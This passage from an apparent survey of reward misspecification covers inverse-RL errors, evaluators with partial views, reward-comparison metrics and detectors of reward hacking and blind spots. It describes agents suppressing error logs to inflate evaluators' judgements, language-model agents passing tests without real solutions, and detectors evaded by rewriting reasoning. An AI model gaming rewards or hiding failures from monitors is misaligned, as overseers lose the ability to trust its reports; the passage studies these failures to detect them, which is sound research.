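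A small error in the assumed discount rate can make a system learn a reward that favours the wrong route. For example, a person who discounts at 0.9 might go directly to a destination, for a reward of 1, rather than through an intermediate stop. If the system assumes that she discounts at 0.88, one reward that fits her choice gives −88 for reaching the stop and 100 for leaving it one step later. At 0.88, the detour is worth 0.88 × 100 − 88 = 0, less than the 1 for going directly. At her real discount rate, it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 88 = 2, so the learned reward favours the route she rejected. If the two rates were closer, larger amounts would produce the same reversal.

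Errors in the transition probabilities are closely connected to missing features. Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of the three moves explains why the person keeps trying to go right. So does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. But if the system wrongly assumes that the floor isn't slippery and every attempt to move right succeeds, the first reward favors moving right and the second penalizes it.

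Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect. A person who barely prefers one option might choose it 51% of the time, and a few misrecorded choices would then reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that considering only rewards of a certain overall size does not remove the problem.

These are worst-case results, since a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. A system that favoured simple explanations would be unlikely to propose a reward of 100 for leaving a stop and a penalty of 88 for reaching it. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may be possible if the true reward is likely to be simple and the system looks for simple rewards. Some mistakes are also harmless. With the Boltzmann-rational model, a wrong value for β doesn't change the inferred ranking. And if the system only needs to copy the person in the same environment,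 it can plan with the same wrong assumptions it used to learn the reward, and the errors cancel. The danger comes when someone treats the learned reward as an account of what the person wants and uses it elsewhere.

Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the proofs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer paper by Skalse and Abate, cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that used several models from behavioural psychology. Mistaken models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Learning the behavioural model from data along with the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper also cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system which learns both from a single set of observations, and selects the simplest combination of model and reward, can always produce useless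 explanations.

### Evaluators with a partial view

In all these cases the agent or the learning system lacked information, but the person judging the agent may lack it instead. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to have grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as an early case of mistaken beliefs leading to mistaken rewards.

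In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on a reward learned from people's choices. In their model, the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the agent by the average reward under that belief. Standard training treats this judgement as accurate, so it favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

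In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1 and can then try to install another package, CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and the evaluator would want to subtract 1 more if the agent does this and the installation fails. The rewards and probabilities below apply the paper's formulas to a case where the installation succeeds half the time.

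If the agent reports errors, it ends with a total of 11 or −4, for a true average of 3.5. The log always shows which outcome occurred, so the evaluator's estimate is also 3.5. If the agent suppresses errors, it ends with 11 or −5, for a true average of 3. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers installed correctly. The evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. It therefore values that log at −2 and estimates the policy's average as (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5.

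| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the agent that suppresses errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a policy looks better than the truly best one partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

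A more suspicious evaluator would help here. If she put the probability of a hidden failure above five in six, she would rate reporting errors above suppressing them. But suspicion can also distort the reward. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true value of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. She values trying to install CUDA and reporting any failure at −2.5, which is its true value. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because reporting the result avoids her suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent lowers the true reward while reducing the evaluator's tendency to underestimate it.

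They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the trade-off as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. An inferior policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true value. In the example, suppressing errors gains 1.5 this way and loses 0.5 in true value. They propose training the agent alongside a monitor that reads the full record and earns rewards for exposing deception.

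Lang and colleagues also considered a learning system that takes into account what the evaluator believes after each log. They tested it with simulated evaluators in four cases. Two used the CUDA task with the probabilities above. In the other two, the agent had to install a package, and a successful installation left no message. With a trusting evaluator, ordinary training produced an agent that skipped the installation but still got credit for completing it. With a suspicious evaluator, ordinary training produced an agent that generated long logs the evaluator didn't want.

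Ordinary training failed in all four cases, while the system that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA task with even odds. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show that she values the two differently. The system could therefore assign a very high reward to succeeding with errors suppressed. More feedback can't resolve this kind of ambiguity, even if the system knows her beliefs exactly.

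Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, because real evaluators don't hold precise probabilities over everything that might have happened, and nobody could write them all down. If the system knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. They prove that the system can use a different list of features from hers if that list can represent every reward and pattern of feedback that hers could, and if its own features leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

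An evaluator who sees everything the agent did may still misjudge it because the consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one that Lang and colleagues study. It examines what users decide after interacting with an AI system and how well those decisions turn out for them. A fuller log wouldn't solve this problem, because users give ratings before the consequences occur.

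## Detecting a misspecified reward

You can't tell whether a reward is misspecified by examining only the reward and the agent. Suppose two towns use the same self-driving car, which drives through puddles because its reward omits splashing. Pedestrians get wet in the first town, but glass screens protect them in the second. The reward, the training record and the car's driving are identical in both towns, but the reward is misspecified only in the first. A test that uses only this information must give the same result for both towns, so it will be wrong about one of them.

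Every detection method therefore needs independent evidence of what people want. Some methods can use this evidence before training starts, while others need a trained agent.

### Checking the written reward

The easiest evidence to get is a person's judgement about a few imagined outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight "sanity checks" for rewards, most of which need no trained agent. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these in detail, often by writing to the authors.

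One check compares the total reward a car gets for driving well but crashing halfway to its destination with the total it gets for staying parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total.

Suppose a car's reward function gives it 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car earns 5 − 3 = 2 points if it crashes halfway, more than the 0 it earns by staying parked.

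A reward that passes this check may still encourage driving when the risk is far too high. If the penalty is 15, crashing halfway earns −10 and arriving safely earns +10, so driving is as good on average as staying parked when half of all trips end in a crash, which is one collision every 15 kilometres. In general, at 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of C makes driving worthwhile for any car that averages more than C kilometres between collisions. Even a penalty of 100, which may look severe, makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes slightly less than once every 100 kilometres.

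Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine rewards and compared it with estimates for American drivers. None of the rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard.)

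A realistic penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Another check is whether the reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring its results. Thirteen of the 19 papers used such rewards. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 papers were studied in detail, and none explained which parts of the reward were hints and which measured the outcomes the designers wanted. One team did notice that its cars took poor lines around a track partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre.

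After training an agent, designers can also test its reward for loopholes. They take a recorded trip that contains some odd behaviour, edit it out while changing as little else as possible, and compare the total reward for the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

The remaining four checks only give warnings. A reward deserves a closer look if it leaves out an outcome people care about, counts one outcome twice (for example, through both a collision penalty and a repair bill), comes with an incomplete description, or was designed by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. This can tailor the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects under others.

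*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't realistically do some of these checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It found no automatic alternative but suggests that software for generating critical traffic scenarios could be a first step. Such software could propose trips to compare, though someone would still have to judge which was better. If neither the designer nor the software includes a trip with a pedestrian beside a puddle, comparing trips won't reveal that the reward omits splashing.

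### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a reference reward is available, as in a benchmark where the true reward is known, researchers can check how closely a learned reward matches it. Subtracting one from the other is not a useful test, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking, while two sets of rewards close to zero can be numerically similar and rank policies in opposite orders.

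To check a learned reward, researchers have usually trained an agent on it and watched what the agent did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the agent may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward was right, or behave well even though the reward was wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

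Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential shaping, which is added reward that can't change which policy is best. To shape a reward, a designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path these additions cancel out, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

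EPIC removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. For example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and arriving in state 2 earns 1 point. A designer adds shaping with potentials of 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | With shaping | Either reward after correction |
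|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards look quite different, but they are identical after the correction. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the corrected rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

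Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards, each by a different method, and designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make EPIC give a misleading result. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward used for training | Distance, sampling random movement | Distance, sampling random and expert movement | True return of the trained agent |
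|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good result, even when the researchers moved the wall and trained new agents. Mirage had the smallest distance of the five faulty rewards when the sample came from random movement, yet it produced one of the worst agents. Random movement rarely reached the spot where the reward was wrong. A mixture of random and expert movement reached it often enough to expose the fault.

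Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward perfectly. But the limit is loose if the agent often makes moves that are rare in the sample. Whoever chooses the sample therefore has to cover the situations where the reward fails without knowing what they are, and the same problem arises when testing a reward by training an agent and watching it.

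Sampling very broadly causes a different problem. EPIC's correction combines states at random, so it may use a learned reward's values for moves that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that these values can be inaccurate because such moves are outside the data the reward was learned from.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances between rewards that use the environment's transition probabilities. On the slippery grid, two quite different rewards gave the same average for each attempt to move right. They rank all policies identically there, so their STARC distance is 0. EPIC treats them as different because it doesn't use the transition probabilities. EPIC's result is more useful if the agent may later move to a dry floor, where the two rewards disagree.

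Knowing the transitions makes stronger guarantees possible. A small STARC distance limits the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, for all policies, not only the best ones. A large distance guarantees that a serious loss is possible. No distance that ignores the transitions can provide the second guarantee in every environment. For instance, if the next state were always random, every policy would do equally well, and even a badly misspecified reward would do no harm.

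Both measures need a reference reward, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a result reached by different methods is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if all the rewards are learned from the same incomplete features. For example, if the features don't record whether dishes are clean, every method may produce a reward for an empty sink.

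### A bad reward or a bad learner?

When a trained agent misbehaves, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training. In a small enough environment, engineers can tell which by calculating exactly which policy earns the most reward and comparing it with the one the agent learned.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this with a teaching tool. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each earlier step. Entering either of two pits, each four steps away, ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10 points, but students can change this penalty. The discount rate is 0.95.

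| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | Goal | Pit |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | Pit | Pit |

Whether the pit's reward was +5 or +20, the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs. Heading for a pit is the best policy only when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774, where the two routes have equal value. The agent therefore optimised a bad reward correctly at +20 but failed to find the best policy at +5. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely reached the goal and never learned its value.

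The two diagnoses require different repairs. Better exploration should help at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent choose the pit more reliably. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

The reward of +5 for falling into a pit still contributed to the failure, because the same algorithm learns to reach the goal when a pit carries the usual penalty of 10. The positive reward made falling into the pit easier to learn, even though it wasn't optimal. The exact solution shows whether the agent's behaviour is optimal under the reward, but a person still has to judge that falling into a pit is bad.

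Few real tasks are small enough to solve exactly, and a simplified version may leave out the situation in which the reward fails. In the merging task, for example, the reward for average speed could favour letting the car merge when the highway has few cars and stopping it when there are many.

### Comparing the proxy with a separate measure

During training, the proxy reward normally rises whether the agent is getting better at the intended task or exploiting a flaw in the reward. To tell which is happening, designers need a second measure that the agent isn't trained on.

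*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a simple case in which the proxy reward is almost useless for detecting misspecification. A robot has 40 steps to deal with four dirty cells. It can vacuum up the dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is the number of cells, at most 24, in which a cheap sensor detects no dirt. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

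Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran each on 20 layouts. The one that hid the dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that did the task as intended averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads. A neural network trained on the proxy then learned to hide dirt and finished with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0.

Osei trained another network with demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. This network delivered two loads, but its proxy score was also 23, so the proxy score alone would not have shown that the repair had changed anything.

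The second measure can be one that is too slow or expensive to use at every step. For example, the designers could weigh the contents of the bin once a week and keep the result out of the reward, much as Zhao and colleagues kept some tests hidden from their coding agents. If the designers start rewarding the robot for the weight, the weight becomes a new proxy, and the robot might fill the bin with gravel to increase it.

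### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

If measuring the true reward for every new agent is impractical, designers may be able to verify one modest policy and look for agents that behave differently from it. Pan and colleagues based their Polynomaly benchmark on this idea, building it from their experiments with networks of different sizes.

It contains 74 trained policies in five tasks, four about traffic and one about COVID restrictions. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases. For each task there is also a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have judged acceptable. The detector has to identify the problematic policies without seeing their true rewards. It works in four steps:

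1. Run the unknown policy several times, 5 times in traffic and 32 times in the COVID task.
2. At regular intervals, record how likely the unknown policy is to take each action, and how likely the trusted policy would be to take each action in the same situation.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using one of two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance.
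4. Combine these measurements into one score for the policy, using either their mean or their range.

A high score means that the trusted policy would often, or at some point, have acted very differently.

Pan and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. In the first task below, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly.

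| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

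Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and one did worse than guessing on the COVID task. The range worked best on that task and on the ontological merging task, perhaps because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one only at a few decisive moments, which an average would hide. But a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know in advance which detector suits the task. The samples are also so small that reordering a single pair in the first task changes the AUROC by almost five percentage points.

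The approach measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful. A much better policy will therefore also look anomalous, and a harmful policy can look normal if each of its actions differs only slightly from the trusted policy's, as in the insulin simulator. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained to avoid triggering a detector may learn to evade it, so the detector would have to withstand such training.

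### Asking what the user expected

A planning agent can also look for a faulty reward before it acts by working out what its user probably expected. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) assume that a user chooses a reward because she believes it will lead to a certain behaviour, but that she may be wrong about what the agent can do or how its environment works. They call the reward misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the agent's real environment violates one of her expectations.

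Under this definition, a correct reward may not exist. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the reward can score only the press itself. If the user is mistaken about which switch is which, any reward she would approve makes the agent press the unsafe one. It is still clear that she expects the agent to end up in the safe state. The agent should therefore try to recover her expectations instead of a hidden true reward.

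The algorithm needs a model of the environment as the user imagines it. From that model, it lists the states that no optimal policy visits, which she may want the agent to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which she may want it to reach. It compiles both lists by linear programming, a standard way of optimising a quantity under constraints, with the visit counts of states and actions as the unknowns. It then searches the real environment for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second. If it finds one, it asks the user nothing. Otherwise it asks about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

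For example, suppose a user sends a robot to an office, believing the corridor is the only way there, but the robot knows a shortcut through a laboratory. If it followed the reward literally, it would take the shortcut. With expectation alignment, it takes the corridor without asking, because that route satisfies both lists. If the corridor turns out to be blocked, it asks whether it must avoid the laboratory.

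Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of gridworld, with up to 144 cells, in which the simulated user had mistaken beliefs about obstacles, doors or terrain. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, depending on the task, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated an average of about one to six expectations per problem. That version couldn't ask questions and skipped the original method's calculation of probabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about inverse reward design itself. The minimax-regret method for choosing questions about side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes when the robot was unsure about every feature.

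The new algorithm never violates an expectation in these tests, but this depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm receives a correct model of the user's beliefs, the user answers every question accurately, and all her expectations are about reaching or avoiding states. She also has to describe the world in terms that the robot's states can express. If she expects the robot to avoid wet paint but its states don't include paint, it can't ask her about that expectation.

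### Detecting reward hacking by language-model agents

An agent built on a language model leaves a transcript of its commands, their results and often its written reasoning. Developers can have a person or another model check this transcript for signs of cheating, provided they know what the task was meant to achieve.

Researchers need many examples of real exploits to study such detectors. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected them from five public benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They told agents to look for ways to pass each task's tests without solving it as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks. This produced 395 candidates, and after further trials and some checking by hand, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks could be hacked.

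The dataset contains 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 transcripts of honest solutions by agents that had not been told to hack. In 2,243 of the hacks, the agent's program passed the tests without implementing any real logic. In 428, the agent replaced or altered system tools. Most exploits each relied on the tests for a particular task, so benchmark maintainers can't fix them all with a single change.

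Bercovich and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each transcript was.

| What the judge received | AUROC | Hacks caught when 5% of honest runs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 96.8% | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 94.7% | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 91.7% | 44% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC by only five percentage points, but it almost halved the share of hacks the judge caught. Even the best result may not be good enough for everyday monitoring. If 100 of 10,000 runs were hacks, a judge that saw full transcripts would catch 82 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

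The scores may also be inflated, because the agents that hacked had been told to. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found that 34% of the rewritten transcripts still seemed to mention an assigned adversarial role. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's median suspicion was 0.94 for agents that had received the instructions but had not earned a reward by hacking, compared with 0.05 for agents that never received them. Some of the instructed agents may have tried to hack and failed, which would justify some of the suspicion. But the judge may also be recognising the instructions, which would be absent if an agent started cheating by itself.

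#### A detector that runs on a laptop

Having a leading model read every transcript is expensive. Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 14 million parameters, for 15 hours on a laptop, after removing the transcripts that mentioned the assigned role. The network converts each transcript into 128 numbers, so that transcripts with similar labels are close together. The labels record whether the agent was told to hack, whether it did and whether it earned the reward. A simple statistical classifier then estimates from the 128 numbers whether the run was a hack.

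On tasks it had not seen in training, this detector reached an AUROC of 94.7% and caught 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When Belenky and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4 on the same 442 transcripts, the detector caught 91% of the hacks and the larger model caught 71%. They estimate that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript.

The small detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning, and its AUROC fell to 62.1% without it. A second version, trained from scratch on actions and results alone, reached 76.3% but caught only 23% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The actions carry some information, particularly when an agent searches for the files that will check its work, but many hacks begin with the same routine commands as honest work.

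The detector is also easy to fool. Belenky and colleagues took 30 hacks that it had caught and had another model rewrite the reasoning in neutral language, leaving the commands unchanged. The detector then missed seven of the 30. In an artificial test, changing a single token (a word or part of a word) raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 88%. A detector like this takes little compute and could still help decide which transcripts deserve a closer look.

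Belenky and colleagues argue that monitors can normally see an agent's reasoning because the software that runs the agent records it. But the reasoning may not stay informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that training on misspecified rewards makes written reasoning less useful to monitors.

#### Whether detectors work on new data

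Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark with 92,761 entries. They tested six general-purpose language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets, without training them for the task.

The AUROC ranged from 81.7% for GPT-5 Nano to 96.2% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of honest examples at the standard threshold, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged only 2%. The four strongest models that completed all the tests were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the other four. Those two datasets most resemble a deployed agent's work, but they also differ from the others in their tasks, length and how people labelled them, so the drop may have several causes.

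Quan and colleagues trained a detector with four billion parameters on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training improved its results on five of the datasets, but on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks, its AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.9%. In a separate test, a detector trained on free-form answers reached 99.7% on new examples of the same kind but 44.5% on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. Detectors can evidently learn patterns specific to a dataset instead of a general concept of cheating.

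All these scores also depend on the labels, and a person or model that labels transcripts can miss an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known shortcuts, such as a hidden solution or a readable copy of the tests, in 89 command-line tasks. Software can then record with certainty whether an agent used one of them, but it can't detect exploits that the researchers didn't plant.

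## Detecting missing state features

An agent can estimate its confidence in a decision, but it bases that estimate on the same state representation that lacks the feature. For example, a car that can't detect ambulances has no way to report that it missed one.

Suppose the puddle car has a correct reward but no pedestrians in its state, and 20% of its fast passes bring a penalty of 10. After 100 fast passes, its estimate of the average penalty has a standard error of 0.4. After 10,000 passes the error is 0.04, so the car has a very precise estimate of about 2. This is right on average but wrong for each pass, because the penalty is always either 0 or 10. If the car had trained in a simulator without pedestrians, the penalty wouldn't have varied in its training data.

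*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) points out that this undermines safety methods that make an agent more cautious when it is uncertain, because the agent makes its serious mistakes when its confidence is high. Software that detects unusual inputs also needs features that distinguish them from ordinary ones, and to this car an ambulance may look like any large white vehicle.

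### What counts as a blind spot

The 2018 paper that introduced the ambulance example proposes learning where such mistakes occur from an oracle, which is a person or a better-informed system that judges or corrects the agent's actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write A(s, a) = 0 if the oracle accepts action a in the real state s, and A(s, a) = 1 if not. If o is a state as the agent sees it and π(o) is the action the agent takes there, then

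o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that looks like o

Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the agent's policy and the oracle's standards as well as on the missing feature. If the puddle car always drives fast, the puddle is a blind spot. If it always slows down, it loses a little time when the pavement is empty. A lenient oracle would accept that loss, so there would be no blind spot, but a strict oracle that accepts only the best action would still find one.

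By this definition, an agent can have a blind spot without missing any features. For example, a car may detect pedestrians but splash them because its reward omits splashing. The oracle's verdicts can help distinguish this kind of fault from a missing feature. If a consistent oracle sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same action in what the agent sees as the same state, the agent must be merging different situations. If the oracle always rejects the action, the fault may lie in the reward or the training.

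### One rejection against many acceptances

A single bad case makes a state a blind spot, so one "unacceptable" verdict is enough to identify it. No number of "acceptable" verdicts can rule out a blind spot, because the dangerous case may not have come up yet. If pedestrians are present on 5% of passes, a car that always drives fast has a 36% chance of getting 20 acceptable verdicts in a row, and a 5% chance of getting 60. If the danger arises once in 1,000 passes, the chance of getting 60 in a row is 94%.

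Judging every action takes constant attention, so it may be easier for the oracle to do the task itself while the agent compares its own actions with the oracle's. But both actions can be acceptable, so a mismatch doesn't prove the agent was wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What determines the situations covered | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
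| Random verdicts | Chance | Whether its own action is acceptable |
| Random comparisons | Chance | Whether its action matches the oracle's |
| Corrections | The agent's policy, until the oracle intervenes | Whether its own action is acceptable |
| Demonstrations | The oracle's policy | Whether its action matches the oracle's |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle's policy | Whether its action matches and, if not, whether it is acceptable |

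### Combining conflicting labels

The agent ends up with a pile of conflicting labels for each state it has visited. To combine them, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which statisticians developed in 1979 to estimate how often different observers make errors. It estimates three quantities: the share α of states that are blind spots, the rate b at which blind spots receive "unacceptable" labels, and the rate c at which safe states do. For a state with u unacceptable and v acceptable labels,

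P(blind spot) = α bᵘ(1 − b)ᵛ / [α bᵘ(1 − b)ᵛ + (1 − α) cᵘ(1 − c)ᵛ]

The algorithm starts by treating the fraction of unacceptable labels in each state as the probability that the state is a blind spot. It estimates the unknown values α, b and c from these probabilities, uses those estimates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose α is 10%, b is 40% and c is 5%. A state with two unacceptable labels out of five then has a 64% probability of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe. If all five labels are acceptable, the probability is about 1%.

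When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, safe states never receive an unacceptable label, so c is set to zero. A single unacceptable label then raises the probability that a state is a blind spot to 100%, as the definition requires. Acceptable labels lower it gradually, but may still lower it too fast for rare dangers, because the algorithm uses one value of b for all blind spots. If most blind spots receive an unacceptable label 40% of the time, five acceptable labels will make a state look safe even if its own danger arises once in 1,000 visits.

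To extend the results to states the agent hasn't visited, Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the features the agent has. This can work only if blind spots correlate with those features. For a car without an ambulance detector, the classifier might still learn that mistakes happen around large white vehicles.

Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common in training. This makes the classifier overestimate the risk, so they set aside 30% of the data and use it to choose a threshold at which the share of flagged states matches the estimated share of blind spots. In use, the agent asks the oracle what to do in flagged states and follows its own policy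 elsewhere.

### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple video games with simulated oracles. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the test version, which stood in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right-hand side was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly under it but couldn't tell it from good fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes. It learned to fly high as it approached them, but in the test version this was dangerous near copper pipes, which it couldn't tell from steel ones.

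The strict oracle accepted only the best action, while the lenient one rejected only the worst 5% of mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird. The table shows how well the classifier found blind spots in Catcher among states that the feedback hadn't covered. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots the classifier found with the share of states it flagged that were blind spots, and has a maximum of 1.

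| Feedback | F1, strict oracle | F1, lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random comparisons | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |

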